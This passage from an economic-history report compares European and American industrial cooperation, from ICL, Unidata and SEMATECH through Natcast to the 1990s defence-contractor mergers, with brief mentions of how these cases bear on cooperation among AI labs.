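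Thales and Leonardo already run a satellite company together, so Bromo would mainly end that company's rivalry with Airbus. If Europe's satellite makers now compete mostly with SpaceX and Chinese firms, as von der Leyen argues, Bromo resembles the original Airbus. But European governments often want to buy satellites in Europe, and the merger would leave them with one fewer supplier.

Cooperation on fighter aircraft has gone worse. France and Germany announced a joint fighter in 2018, and Spain joined in 2020. The French maker Dassault wanted a larger share of the work, while Airbus wanted an equal one, according to *France and Germany Set to End Future Combat Air System Program* (D'Urso, 2026). The programme never built the test aircraft that was due to fly in 2026, and the finished fighter slipped from 2040 to at least 2045. President Macron and Chancellor Merz gave up on the programme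 in June 2026. Sprenger (2026), in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*, blames years of quarrels over leadership and intellectual property.

Dassault already makes a complete fighter, the Rafale, and believes it could build the next one alone. None of Airbus's founders could have challenged Boeing alone, so they had much more reason to compromise than Dassault does. On 28 October Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, said the company could join the British, Japanese and Italian fighter project, according to Euronews' *Airbus eyes UK-Japan-Italy fighter jet deal after rival collapse* (2026). Airbus wants a decision soon but will follow the German and Spanish governments, Aviation Week's *Airbus Wants Decision Soon On Future Fighter Plan* reports.

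### ICL, 1968

Airbus's success led many people, especially in France, to suggest using the same policy in other industries. Seabright asked in *National and European Champions* whether the lessons of Airbus would apply to those industries. Governments had already tried something similar with computers. In the 1960s IBM sold well over half of the world's computers, and European computer makers, like European aircraft makers, were small.

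In July 1968 Britain's Labour government brought together the country's two main computer makers, International Computers and Tabulators and the computer business of English Electric. The new company, International Computers Limited (ICL), was the largest computer maker outside the United States. The government gave it £13.5 million for research and bought about a tenth of its shares. Government departments also favoured ICL for large computers. *ICL* (Campbell-Kelly 1989) tells the company's history.

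The merger left ICL with two incompatible product ranges. One firm's 1900 series had its own instruction set and way of storing data, while the other's System 4 largely followed IBM's design, so programs written for one would not run on the other. If ICL had dropped either range, its customers would have had to rewrite their programs, and many might have switched to IBM at that point. ICL therefore kept both ranges and started work on a third to replace them. For several years it could save less money than the merger's supporters had hoped.

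ICL launched its new range, the 2900 series, in October 1974, six years after the merger. The government lent ICL another £40 million in the meantime. IBM had taken the same length of time to replace System/360, from its introduction in 1964 to 1970. Smaller, cheaper computers from newer American firms were also winning customers who no longer needed a large central machine.

ICL did well for a few years, but in 1979 IBM brought out much cheaper machines, and a recession and a strong pound followed. In 1981 the government had to guarantee £200 million of loans to keep ICL in business. The company turned to Fujitsu of Japan for its chips, and Fujitsu bought 80% of ICL in 1990. By then ICL had lasted over twenty years as a British computer maker, longer than anyone could have expected of its two parents separately, but it had not become a serious rival to IBM.

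### Unidata, 1973 to 1975

In 1964 the American company General Electric took control of France's leading computer maker, Machines Bull, and the United States held up the sale of large computers that France wanted for its nuclear weapons programme. The French government responded in 1966 by combining several smaller firms into a national computer maker, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII). Cohen (2007), in *Industrial Policies in France*, calls the wider policy "High Tech Colbertism", after Louis XIV's finance minister. The policy backed large projects in advanced industries to gain economies of scale.

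CII was too small to compete with IBM, so in 1973 it joined Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in a venture called Unidata. The partners planned one family of compatible computers and divided the work among themselves, as the Airbus partners did with an aircraft. They split the range by size, with Philips making the smallest machines. The A300 was a new aircraft with no existing users, but the Unidata partners already had customers, whose programs ran on three different architectures. Siemens had based its computers on designs from the American company RCA, which left the computer business in 1971, and CII had started with machines licensed from another American firm. The partners had to persuade these customers to move to the new range while IBM tried to win them over.

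The venture also depended on the French government, which supported CII with subsidies and orders. One of CII's main shareholders, the Compagnie Générale d'Électricité, competed with Siemens in other electrical equipment and opposed the partnership. In May 1975 the government of a new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, decided to merge CII with Machines Bull, which by then belonged largely to the American firm Honeywell. Siemens and Philips ended Unidata later that year. Philips soon gave up large computers, while Siemens went on selling the planned range under its own name and later bought its biggest machines from Fujitsu.

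### What else could explain the failures

Two failures, ICL and Unidata, are weak evidence against merging firms in a fast-moving industry. IBM also defeated many companies that had not merged, including General Electric and RCA, which were much richer than ICL and left the computer business in 1970 and 1971. Unidata shows that one partner's politics can destroy a joint venture, but it provides little evidence about whether its computers would have sold, because the French government ended it before customers had much chance to judge them.

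Japan also used government support against IBM, with better results. In the early 1970s its trade ministry subsidised the country's six main computer makers and encouraged them to develop new machines in three pairs. The firms stayed separate and competed for customers. Fujitsu and Hitachi, one of the pairs, became strong makers of large computers that could run IBM's programs. Both also benefited from a protected home market, and Fujitsu from a partnership with Gene Amdahl, an architect of IBM's System/360. Even so, Japan's success makes it hard to blame ICL's and Unidata's troubles simply on government involvement or the speed of change.

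The time it takes to combine products is a more convincing explanation than the number of failures. Boeing introduced the 747 in 1969 and was still selling it in 1998, so Airbus could lose money for twenty years without its aircraft becoming obsolete. Airlines could also add a few Airbuses to a fleet of Boeings, whereas a company that changed its computers had to rewrite its programs. ICL took six years to offer its customers a common successor to their existing computers, and by then the other computers they could buy had changed.

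## SEMATECH, 1987 to 1996

In 1987, American chipmakers formed the consortium SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology". They pooled only some of their manufacturing research, so unlike ICL's founders, they did not have to combine incompatible products. Some writers now call for a SEMATECH for AI.

### Fear of Japan and the 1984 law

In the mid-1970s, American companies had about two thirds of the world market for chips and almost all of the market for chipmaking equipment. William Spencer, who ran SEMATECH from 1990 to 1997, gives these figures in the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration*. Japan's government and chipmakers then began a joint research programme, and people in both countries believed it had greatly improved Japanese manufacturing. By 1985 Japan had overtaken the United States as the leading producer of chips. GAO's *Federal Research*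 (1990) found that four of the five largest equipment suppliers were Japanese by 1989. A Defense Department panel warned in 1987 that American weapons might come to depend on foreign chips.

American antitrust law had made it risky for rivals to respond together, because anyone harmed by an illegal agreement between competitors could sue them for three times the damage. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 required courts to weigh the benefits of joint research against its harm to competition, and limited damages to the actual loss if the partners registered their venture with the government. It did not allow them to fix prices or divide up customers. AI labs that want to cooperate on safety now face a similar question about how much cooperation the law allows.

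### Fourteen members and a federal grant

SEMATECH's founders incorporated it in August 1987 and based it in Austin, Texas. Its 14 members included Intel, IBM, Motorola, Texas Instruments and AT&T. GAO's *Federal Research* (1992) puts the members' share of American chipmaking capacity at about 80%. In December Congress authorised the Defense Department to contribute up to $100 million a year, which the members had to match. Only American-owned companies could join, and in 1988 SEMATECH turned away a Japanese chipmaker with operations in the United States.

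Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year, as Irwin and Klenow report in *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996). These limits favoured big companies, since a firm with chip sales of $50 million would have paid 2% of them and a firm with sales of $3 billion only 0.5%.

Members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for between six months and two and a half years. According to CSIS, many companies sent their best engineers, partly because Robert Noyce, SEMATECH's first chief executive and a founder of Intel, persuaded them to. These engineers had enough standing at their companies to get them to use what the engineers had learned. Some also promoted pet projects from their own companies, so SEMATECH set up an investment council to make the competition for contracts more open.

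Congress wanted the industry to lead, so it restricted the Defense Department's power to change the research programme. The department's research agency, DARPA, had a seat on the board but no vote. DARPA funded SEMATECH through grants, which did not fix targets years ahead as an ordinary defence contract would have, and SEMATECH soon needed the freedom to change its targets.

### From rivals to suppliers

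The founders had planned to spend more than 80% of the budget inside SEMATECH, mostly on a factory where engineers from rival companies would develop advanced manufacturing methods together. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH describes a plan to make two kinds of memory chip in 1989 with features 0.8 microns (0.0008 millimetres) across, and then to move on to smaller and smaller features.

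But members were wary of telling each other much. Spencer recalled an engineer whose company had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet". A chipmaker's manufacturing process largely determines what proportion of its chips work, and therefore its costs. A company with a good process had little reason to teach it to competitors.

In 1989 an internal study found that the members were planning to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, which threatened to put some of those suppliers out of business. SEMATECH therefore moved much of its money from joint work among chipmakers to projects with equipment makers. Funding for these projects rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half the budget. SEMATECH stopped work on testing and packaging chips, and used only about 60% of its factory's capacity.

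GAO attributes this change to the suppliers' weakness, not to secrecy, but secrecy helps explain why the new plan suited the members better. An improved machine helps every chipmaker that buys it, and none has to reveal how it runs its factory. Members became more open over time, and in many cases they discovered that they had been protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with the same problems.

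The new approach favoured quick results. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* reports that about 80% of SEMATECH's research money went to projects meant to produce something usable within one to three years. DARPA was uneasy about the move away from longer-term research but did not stop it. GAO mainly criticised SEMATECH for building an expensive factory before examining the suppliers' problems.

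### What the members gained

Much of SEMATECH's most useful work was coordination. It encouraged the industry to draw up roadmaps, which were shared timetables of when chipmakers would need each new generation of technology. These let toolmakers start developing machines years ahead with less risk that nobody would want them. SEMATECH also created common ways to test equipment, so suppliers had to adapt their machines less for each customer. One member told GAO that the companies would never have agreed on such standards if they had kept acting alone.

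SEMATECH found a way for rivals to compare their factories. Members submitted about 50 measures of performance, and each got back everyone's figures with the names removed, so it could recognise only its own. One company found that it was paying more for electricity than any other member and used the figures to get a lower price from its supplier, while others discovered that they were falling behind.

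Intel paid SEMATECH about $17 million a year and believed the consortium had saved it $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production. By 1992 SEMATECH was close to showing that it could make state-of-the-art chips using only American equipment. That would make American equipment as good as Japanese equipment, which fell short of SEMATECH's original goal of world leadership. Japanese factories still had higher yields and therefore lower costs per chip.

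### GCA and the members who left

SEMATECH spent $75 million trying to revive GCA, an American maker of steppers, the machines that project a circuit pattern onto one small area of silicon after another. GCA had pioneered these machines in the 1970s but then lost most of its market to the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. GCA closed anyway, and CSIS calls the investment perhaps the consortium's biggest failure.

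SEMATECH could pay GCA to develop a better stepper, but it could not make its members buy one. The members were competing with each other as well as with Japan, so they could not risk choosing a machine out of loyalty. A single merged chipmaker might have kept GCA in business with its orders, but if the steppers had performed poorly, all of its factories would have suffered.

LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they would leave SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had stopped developing processes for advanced chips and was giving cash to equipment companies instead. Any member could leave on two years' notice, so SEMATECH's managers had to keep persuading companies that membership was worth the money.

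Most small chipmakers never joined. GAO interviewed executives at ten companies outside SEMATECH, and most said they could not afford the minimum fee. These companies had generally gained little or nothing from SEMATECH's research, although five of the ten executives thought it was helping the industry's competitive position at least moderately. At first, suppliers that developed equipment with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. This rule rewarded companies for joining but angered both suppliers and non-members, and SEMATECH suspended it in late 1991. Members could still order new machines six to nine months before anyone else.

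### Did members do more research or less?

Irwin and Klenow compared two explanations of what SEMATECH did. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, it got companies to pay for research that benefits the whole industry, which each would otherwise have left to the others, so members' total research spending should have risen by at most the 1% of sales they paid in. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members did together the research they had been doing separately, so their total research spending should have fallen.

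They describe a member's effective research, RE, with the equation

RE = RI + (1 + λ) × θ × RS.

RI is what the company spends on its own research, and RS is what the members together pay into SEMATECH. The government adds λ dollars for each dollar the members pay. The last term, θ, is how much a dollar of SEMATECH's research is worth to the company compared with a dollar of its own.

Suppose that 14 members of equal size each pay in 1% of their sales and the government matches it, so that λ is 1. SEMATECH then adds 2 × 14 × θ, or 28θ, per cent of sales to each member's effective research. A member that wants only as much effective research as before can cut its own research by this amount. Its total spending, including the fee, then falls by 28θ − 1 per cent of sales. If θ is 0.1, the fall is 1.8% of sales.

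To test this, Irwin and Klenow collected the accounts of 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993. Only six were SEMATECH members, because the sample excluded companies such as IBM whose main business was not chips. Members' research spending averaged 10.5% of sales before 1988 and 11.4% afterwards. Among the other companies it rose much more, from 7.4% to 11.3%, possibly because new companies did more research than the ones they replaced. Irwin and Klenow therefore adjusted for each company's usual spending, its spending in the previous year, its age and changes that affected the whole industry. They estimated that membership reduced research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales. A reduction of 1.4 points would have been about $300 million in 1991, or 9% of all research spending in the sample.

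By the formula above, a reduction of 1.4 points means θ was a little under 0.09. Each dollar a member paid in would have replaced about $2.40 of its own research, or $1.20 if the government had paid nothing. If so, membership was worth slightly more than it cost, even without the subsidy.

Irwin and Klenow conclude that the evidence favours the sharing hypothesis, under which members learned as much as before for less money, to everyone's benefit. They add that companies have good reason to save money this way even without a subsidy.

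But spending would also fall if the members did less research. Companies do some research to win customers from each other, and rivals who plan it together may find that they can all get by with less. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require knowing how much the members learned, and the study's productivity estimates were too imprecise to show that. The profit estimates are ambiguous too. Members' profits rose by five to seven percentage points of sales relative to other companies' profits, several times what members could have saved on research. The comparison also shows only how members differed from non-members, and non-members may have raised their own spending to keep up.

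Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, found serious mistakes in Irwin and Klenow's study. Irwin and Klenow had swapped their results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. They had also reported one reduction as 1.04 percentage points when it should have been about 0.01. Twelve of the study's 71 companies were not directly involved in making chips. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years of data, but the margins of error remained large, and the results changed with the choice of companies and years. They cautiously concluded that SEMATECH seemed to have reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

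Flamm and Wang also disagreed that sharing must reduce research. Suppose two companies each need $60 million of groundwork before they can start a $50 million project of their own, which would earn $100 million. Alone, each would have to spend $110 million to earn $100 million, so neither begins. If they split the groundwork, each spends $80 million and both go ahead. Flamm and Wang also pointed out that research can be worth more to society than to the company that pays for it, even if no rival can copy the results, so a subsidy may be justified whichever hypothesis is right.

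Two other studies looked for the benefits more directly. Flamm and Wang report that Link, Teece and Finan asked members what a sample of finished projects had been worth to them, and used the answers to calculate a rate of return on the companies' investment. The members had never tracked these benefits consistently, so their answers were partly guesses. But the study probably underestimated the return, because it counted a benefit as zero if a company would not put a figure on it. It did not try to measure the benefits to anyone else.

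John Horrigan looked instead at how share prices reacted to SEMATECH's technical announcements. The announcements clearly raised the value of members such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, which made chips and used them in their own computers, but did little for members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel. Perhaps investors expected competition to force chipmakers to pass their savings on to customers. Some non-members seemed to gain as well, which suggests that SEMATECH's work spread beyond the companies that paid for it.

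### How much of the recovery was SEMATECH's doing

American companies regained their lead in chips by the mid-1990s. Spencer thinks SEMATECH clearly played a role, but other changes also helped. The dollar lost about half its value against the yen between early 1985 and the end of 1987, which made American chips cheaper abroad. In the 1986 trade agreement, Japan promised to stop selling chips below cost and to open its market to foreign ones. Demand was also moving from memory chips, where Japanese companies were strongest, to microprocessors, where Intel led. Irwin and Klenow think these changes may explain most of the recovery.

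American chipmakers' profits began to recover in 1988, when SEMATECH had barely started work, which suggests that it didn't start the recovery. Its budget was also small compared with companies' own research spending. The 71 companies in Irwin and Klenow's sample, which excludes IBM and AT&T, spent $3.2 billion on research in 1991, sixteen times SEMATECH's usual annual budget.

SEMATECH probably did more for the equipment makers, since so much of its money went to them. GAO reported that their share of the world market had stopped falling by 1992. Members said that SEMATECH had led them to buy more American machines. According to Tech Monitor, 80% of the chipmaking equipment at Motorola's plant in Austin was American. But the weak dollar had also made American machines cheaper.

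### Giving up the subsidy

In the early 1990s DARPA decided to divide its money for research on chip manufacturing among several recipients instead of giving it all to SEMATECH. Congress renewed the subsidy in 1993, but the next year SEMATECH announced it would stop relying on it. This may not have been much of a sacrifice, since Irwin and Klenow mention reports of an unwritten understanding from 1987 that the money would stop after ten years if SEMATECH succeeded. The payments ended in the 1996 fiscal year, and the remaining members then paid in more than they had before. Flamm and Wang regard this as the only certain evidence that many of them found SEMATECH worth having.

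NASA's suppliers fought to keep the money for the Space Launch System, but SEMATECH's members had large businesses of their own and did not need the subsidy to survive. They also paid half the consortium's costs, which gave them a reason to object if its work became useless.

Without federal money, SEMATECH had less reason to keep foreign companies out. In 1995 it decided to work with them on equipment for larger silicon wafers, the discs that manufacturers cut into chips. By 1999 it had become International SEMATECH, and five of its 13 members were soon foreign. A research complex in Albany, New York, later absorbed it.

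### The National Semiconductor Technology Center

In 2022 the CHIPS Act provided $11 billion for chip research, including money for a new consortium, the National Semiconductor Technology Center. The Biden administration chose Natcast, a non-profit created for the purpose in 2023, to run it. The new consortium was quite different from SEMATECH, which people often cited as its precedent.

| | SEMATECH | The new centre under Natcast |
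|---|---|---|
| Who started it | Chipmakers | The federal government |
| Federal money | About $100 million a year | Up to $7.4 billion in all |
| Other money | At least half the budget, from members | Membership fees, expected to matter more later |
| Members | 14 American chip companies | About 200 companies and universities |
| Main purpose | Better manufacturing within a few years | Long-term research, prototypes and training |
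| End of federal money | By agreement, in fiscal 1996 | Cancelled by the Commerce Department in August 2025 |

Some supporters wanted the centre to avoid SEMATECH's focus on the immediate needs of established companies. *How to Make the NSTC a Moonshot Success* (2024), from the Washington think tank IFP, called for riskier research and a strong central campus to guard against capture by industry. It recommended Imec as a model. This Belgian research centre began in 1984 with only public money, and by 2024 it got 75% of its budget from industry.

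Natcast had no time to make that change. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, cancelled its funding in August 2025 and, according to Goetzel, gave it two weeks' notice. The Commerce Department said the previous administration had created Natcast illegally. The Justice Department had concluded that officials may not set up a corporation to act as a government agency unless a law specifically allows it. But *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the Justice Department had earlier suggested informally that the plan was lawful. Lutnick also objected that the agreement made it hard for later administrations to stop paying. Its designers had wanted this in order to protect long-term research from changes of government.

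Natcast dismissed its staff and closed in September 2025. Work stopped on its three planned research facilities, in New York, Arizona and California. The government recovered most of the money it had paid out, but lost $64.1 million on leases and other closing costs, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026).

The Commerce Department now invests in individual companies and often takes shares in return. By July 2026 it had awarded $900 million of the research money to three companies in this way, including $500 million to SandboxAQ, which uses AI to look for new chipmaking materials. In April the department published a charter under which it would run the centre itself. GAO reported in August that the department still had no detailed plan for doing so, and that it had lost at least two years of planning because of the change. In May, Commerce officials had not yet contacted the Defense Department,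 although the law requires the two departments to set up the centre together. The Commerce Department agreed to draw up a plan.

SEMATECH's members could carry on when the government left, but Natcast depended on the government for nearly all its money and had not yet built the facilities that companies might have paid to use. A former Commerce Department official told Zhang that companies had put years of work into the centre and that many would probably not take part in whatever replaced it.

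## The American defence mergers, 1993 to 2006

SEMATECH's members pooled some of their research but kept competing. In the same decade, American weapons makers merged outright, and their main customer, the Department of Defense, encouraged them. The Cold War had ended, and between 1985 and 1995 the defence budget fell by 30% after inflation. Spending on equipment fell by 60%, and many factories had too little work.

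### The dinner and the memorandum

In 1993 Les Aspin, President Clinton's first defence secretary, and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of the largest defence companies to dinner at the Pentagon. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025) describes how Perry showed the 20 to 25 guests a graph and told them the budget could no longer support so many companies. He expected some to fail and encouraged the others to merge, which would save on overheads. Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, named the evening the Last Supper.

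That year an internal Pentagon study concluded that the country needed two fighter makers instead of five and one bomber maker instead of three. But Aspin and Perry refused to choose which companies would survive, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* (1998). Perry later said of the companies that would go out of business, "We will stand by and watch it happen." Augustine argued that ten strong competitors would be better than two, but the choice was between ten weak ones and two strong ones.

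The department also offered to help pay for closing factories, moving equipment and laying off workers after a merger. It had always paid a share of such costs when one contractor reorganised itself, as GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring* explains, but not when the reorganisation followed a merger. On 21 July 1993 John Deutch, the under-secretary in charge of acquisition, wrote a memorandum that let merged companies bill the department too, a policy critics called "payoffs for layoffs".

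Lawrence Korb, who had been a defence official under President Reagan, attacked the memorandum. Korb (1996), in *Merger Mania*, reports that Deutch acted after the chief executives of Martin Marietta, Lockheed, Loral and Hughes had pressured Perry. The department's own contract specialists told Deutch that they had always refused such claims, including one for $112 million from Hughes. Deutch nevertheless called the memorandum a clarification of existing rules and did not announce it. Congress found out by accident nine months later, when Martin Marietta asked for about $60 million towards the $208 million it had paid for General Dynamics' space division.

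### Four big mergers and one that failed

Carril and Duggan identify four large mergers between leading contractors and report how much of the Pentagon's contract spending went to these companies before and after.

| Merging companies | Completed | Combined share in 1990 | Merged company's share in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northrop and Grumman | 1994 | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Lockheed and Martin Marietta | 1995 | 5.7% | 11.4% |
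| Boeing and McDonnell Douglas | 1997 | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| Raytheon and Hughes Aircraft, with Texas Instruments' defence business | 1997 | 5.8%, without Texas Instruments | 5.0% |

The share of the five largest contractors rose from 21.7% to 31.3% over the decade, but not mainly because they took work from other companies. Only Lockheed Martin ended up with a much larger share than its two main predecessors, and it had also absorbed General Dynamics' aircraft division, General Electric's defence business and Loral.

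McDonnell Douglas was the Pentagon's largest contractor in 1990. By the end of 1996 it had lost the competition to build the Joint Strike Fighter, the next big American combat aircraft, and few airlines still wanted its airliners. American regulators let Boeing buy the company because they no longer considered it a serious competitor in the airliner market. The European Commission approved the deal only after Boeing promised not to enforce contracts that made it the sole supplier to three American airlines for twenty years.

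Critics often blame Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas for its later troubles, including the two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. They argue that managers from McDonnell Douglas led Boeing to put costs ahead of engineering. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the crashes came more than twenty years after the merger, and Boeing was also under strong pressure from Airbus to bring out the aircraft quickly.

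In July 1997 Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman announced that they would merge as well. The new company would have received 28% of the Pentagon's budget for procurement and research. The Justice Department, with the Pentagon's support, sued to block the merger. It argued that the merger would reduce competition in military aircraft, airborne radar, sonar and the devices that protect aircraft from missiles.

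The government also worried about vertical integration, in which one company makes both a finished weapon and its components. A company that builds both fighters and radars can choose its own radar for its fighter, and independent radar makers may never get to bid. It can also supply its rivals. Korb noted that Loral sold components to McDonnell Douglas for an aircraft competing against one from Lockheed Martin, Loral's new owner. Augustine himself had warned in 1996 that some companies were starting to shut out other suppliers. The government asked Lockheed Martin to sell some of its electronics businesses, but the company refused, and the two firms gave up the merger in July 1998.

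Jacques Gansler, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that consolidation should probably continue but had to stop before two suppliers became one. The government has since objected to vertical mergers on similar grounds. Lockheed Martin dropped its purchase of the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne in February 2022 after the Federal Trade Commission sued, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security's—Not Competition's—Sake*.

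### What "51 to 5" counts

The Department of Defense says the number of prime contractors fell from 51 to 5, a count it took from a government commission's 2002 report. Air & Space Forces Magazine had used the same two numbers in 1998, but with a different list. Its 51 were companies from 1984 that had since become part of five groups. Those groups included Litton, whereas the department's five include General Dynamics. Some of the magazine's 51 had been major subcontractors, and many had never competed with each other. The figure therefore shows how many businesses the big groups absorbed, but not how many bids the Pentagon could expect for a missile or a ship. The department's figures for individual types of weapon are more useful for that.

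| American suppliers of | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

### Would they have merged anyway?

Mullins, who was a senior adviser at the Pentagon, argues that the industry was already in trouble before the dinner, which is usually said to have turned a healthy, competitive industry into a handful of giants. By one estimate, the number of companies supplying the Pentagon in important sectors fell from 118,489 in 1982 to 38,007 in 1987, while defence budgets were still high. Foreign competition was destroying the civilian business of many of these firms. By 1985 the military accounted for 93% of the work in American shipyards. Lockheed and Martin Marietta had fought off takeovers in the 1980s, which left them deeper in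 debt and more dependent on defence.

Some markets were also highly concentrated before the mergers. In 1989 the four largest makers of fighter aircraft had 97% of the business. Donald Yockey, Deutch's predecessor, told executives in 1992 that mergers were inevitable, a year before Perry said much the same. Mullins also cites two statistical studies. Nayantara Hensel found that defence mergers followed the number of mergers in the whole economy more closely than they followed the defence budget. Ryan Brady and Victoria Greenfield concluded that the industry would have consolidated with or without the Pentagon's approval.

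These studies make it unlikely that the dinner caused the wave of mergers, but they cannot rule out some effect. Companies may have merged sooner, or with closer rivals, because they expected the government to help pay and not to object. GAO's *Defense Industry Consolidation* (1994) counted four large deals in the 16 months up to December 1993 and five in roughly the first seven months of 1994. Mullins accepts that the policy may have sped up consolidation and helped some mergers escape antitrust challenges they deserved.

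Korb objected to the subsidy, not to the mergers themselves. He argued that companies would merge without it wherever that made business sense. Northrop and Martin Marietta had bid against each other for Grumman, and Grumman's shareholders received nearly 40% more than the market price. He also thought the industry exaggerated its hardship by measuring the decline from 1985, the peak of Reagan's military build-up. Procurement spending had more than doubled in the five years before that.

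### Prices and contracts after the mergers

Carril and Duggan studied how the mergers affected the way the Pentagon buys. They used records of 4.3 million contract actions (new contracts and changes to existing ones) from 1985 to 2001, and sorted them into 97 markets, such as guided missiles or research. They looked for changes in competition that came from the mergers alone. Simply comparing markets with few and many suppliers would mislead, because a company may win a whole market by being better than its rivals.

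They measured concentration by squaring each company's share of a market and adding up the squares. A monopoly scores 1, and ten equal companies score 0.1. If two companies with shares a and b merge, the score rises by

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab.

This depends on how much the two companies overlap. Before Lockheed and Martin Marietta merged, Martin Marietta had 20.7% of the market for guns and similar weapons, but Lockheed had only 0.02%, so the merger made almost no difference there. In guided missiles they had 4.9% and 21.6%, and the predicted score rose by about 0.02. One merger therefore affected some markets strongly and others hardly at all, and the study could compare them. The basic equation is

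Y_it = α_i + λ_t + βH_it + ε_it,

where Y_it is the outcome in market i and year t, and H_it is the concentration score. The terms α_i and λ_t allow for each market's usual level and for changes that affected every market in a given year, and ε_it is what remains unexplained. The number of interest is β, the effect of concentration. To estimate it, Carril and Duggan used only the part of H_it that they could predict from the companies' shares before each merger.

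If two companies with 10% of a market each merge, the score rises by 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02. β was 3.41 for the share of money that the Pentagon awarded without competition or after a single bid, so this share rises by 0.02 × 3.41, or about 7 percentage points, from an average of 42%. β was −2.56 for fixed-price contracts, so their share falls by about 5 points, and the share of cost-plus contracts rises by the same amount from an average of 15%.

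Companies might have chosen to merge in markets where they already expected competition to weaken. Carril and Duggan tested this using the blocked merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. Competition did not decline in the markets where these two companies overlapped, as it should have if expectations were the cause. The same test was less conclusive for cost-plus contracts. Carril and Duggan also simulated random mergers between other contractors, and found that a result as strong as theirs would appear by chance about 4% of the time for competition and 8% for contract type.

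The study found no clear sign that the worse terms led to higher costs. Spending fell in the markets that the mergers affected most, but this is weak evidence by itself, because the records do not show quantities and the Pentagon may have bought less. Carril and Duggan also examined 194 major weapons programmes, 118 of them run by companies that merged. After a merger, a programme's total cost was 1% to 2% higher than expected, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 13%, so the study rules out a very large increase but not a moderate one.

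### Buyer power and its limits

Carril and Duggan favour buyer power as the explanation. The American government provides about 70% of Lockheed Martin's revenue, so if the company overcharges for one aircraft, it risks losing the next contract. The Pentagon also has to report the costs of big programmes to Congress, which makes overruns hard to hide. The mergers may also have made the companies more efficient, which would have kept prices down even without a powerful buyer, but the study cannot separate the two effects.

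The Pentagon had several ways to use its power even when only one American supplier remained. Eleanor Spector, its director of procurement, listed some of them in 1998. The Pentagon could buy components itself and hand them to the main contractor, break up exclusive partnerships between suppliers, or invite foreign bids. It could also compare different kinds of equipment that did the same job. For example, when the C-17 military transport became too expensive, it considered buying ordinary cargo aircraft instead.

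These methods require skilled staff, and the government was laying such staff off. Mullins reports that the defence acquisition workforce fell by half between 1989 and 1999. From 2001 to 2015 it grew by 21%, while the value of the contracts it managed grew by 43%. Even a government that is the only customer is in a weak bargaining position if its officials cannot tell whether a price is reasonable.

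The study also leaves out some ways a supplier can exploit a lack of competition. A company might keep its price steady but do less testing or deliver late. Carril and Duggan could not measure quality directly. Their data also stop in 2001, when the merged companies had existed for only four to seven years, and many big weapons take longer than that to develop.

*Evaluating Consolidation and the Threat of Monopolies within Industrial Sectors* (Hunter, Sanders and Huitink, 2018) found that contracts from 2007 to 2016 exceeded their cost ceilings less often in concentrated broad sectors but more often in concentrated narrow industries. The Pentagon also cancelled fewer contracts where there were few suppliers. Carril and Duggan had found something similar and took it as a sign that costs had not risen. Fewer cancellations could equally mean that officials put up with poor work because they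 had nobody else to hire.

### Savings and spare capacity

The companies promised large savings. Augustine said that the merger that created Lockheed Martin had eliminated 14 million square feet of factory space and saved $1.8 billion a year, most of which would go to the government. Hughes said that buying General Dynamics' missile division had saved the Pentagon $600 million, but in 1994 the department's inspector general could not verify the claim.

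Later audits were more favourable. GAO's *Defense Restructuring Costs* (1997) examined five mergers and acquisitions and found that the government saved nearly $2 for every dollar it paid towards restructuring, mostly through lower overheads. But GAO explained two months later that most of these savings were future costs the companies expected to avoid, which do not appear in their accounts. The comparison is also valid only if the companies would not have restructured without the payments. If Mullins and Korb are right that the companies would have merged anyway, the government could have had the savings for less.

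GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998) found that the industry was more concentrated than at any time in fifty years, but found little evidence of harm to weapons programmes. Many of the mergers were still too recent to judge.

Much of the saving came from giving up spare capacity. Augustine pointed out that two full factories are more efficient than four half-full ones. But in a long war, the unused capacity would allow production to grow quickly. Gansler knowingly accepted this loss because he thought future wars would end before anyone could build more ships or aircraft. He wanted to keep reserve capacity only for things such as munitions and spare parts. But idle munitions factories also cost money in peacetime. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States struggled to replace the missiles and artillery shells it sent there.

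Mullins does not think the mergers caused this shortage. The Army had been closing munitions plants after every war, and between 1990 and 2001 government munitions facilities fell from 28 to 13 and contractor-run ones from 163 to 69. Companies had also adopted just-in-time production, in which parts arrive only when workers need them. Pentagon contracts rewarded low cost and did not require spare capacity, so even a competitive industry would have had little reason to keep it. Still, the mergers gave companies an opportunity to close factories, and the government helped pay for the closures.

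### Patents and open competitions

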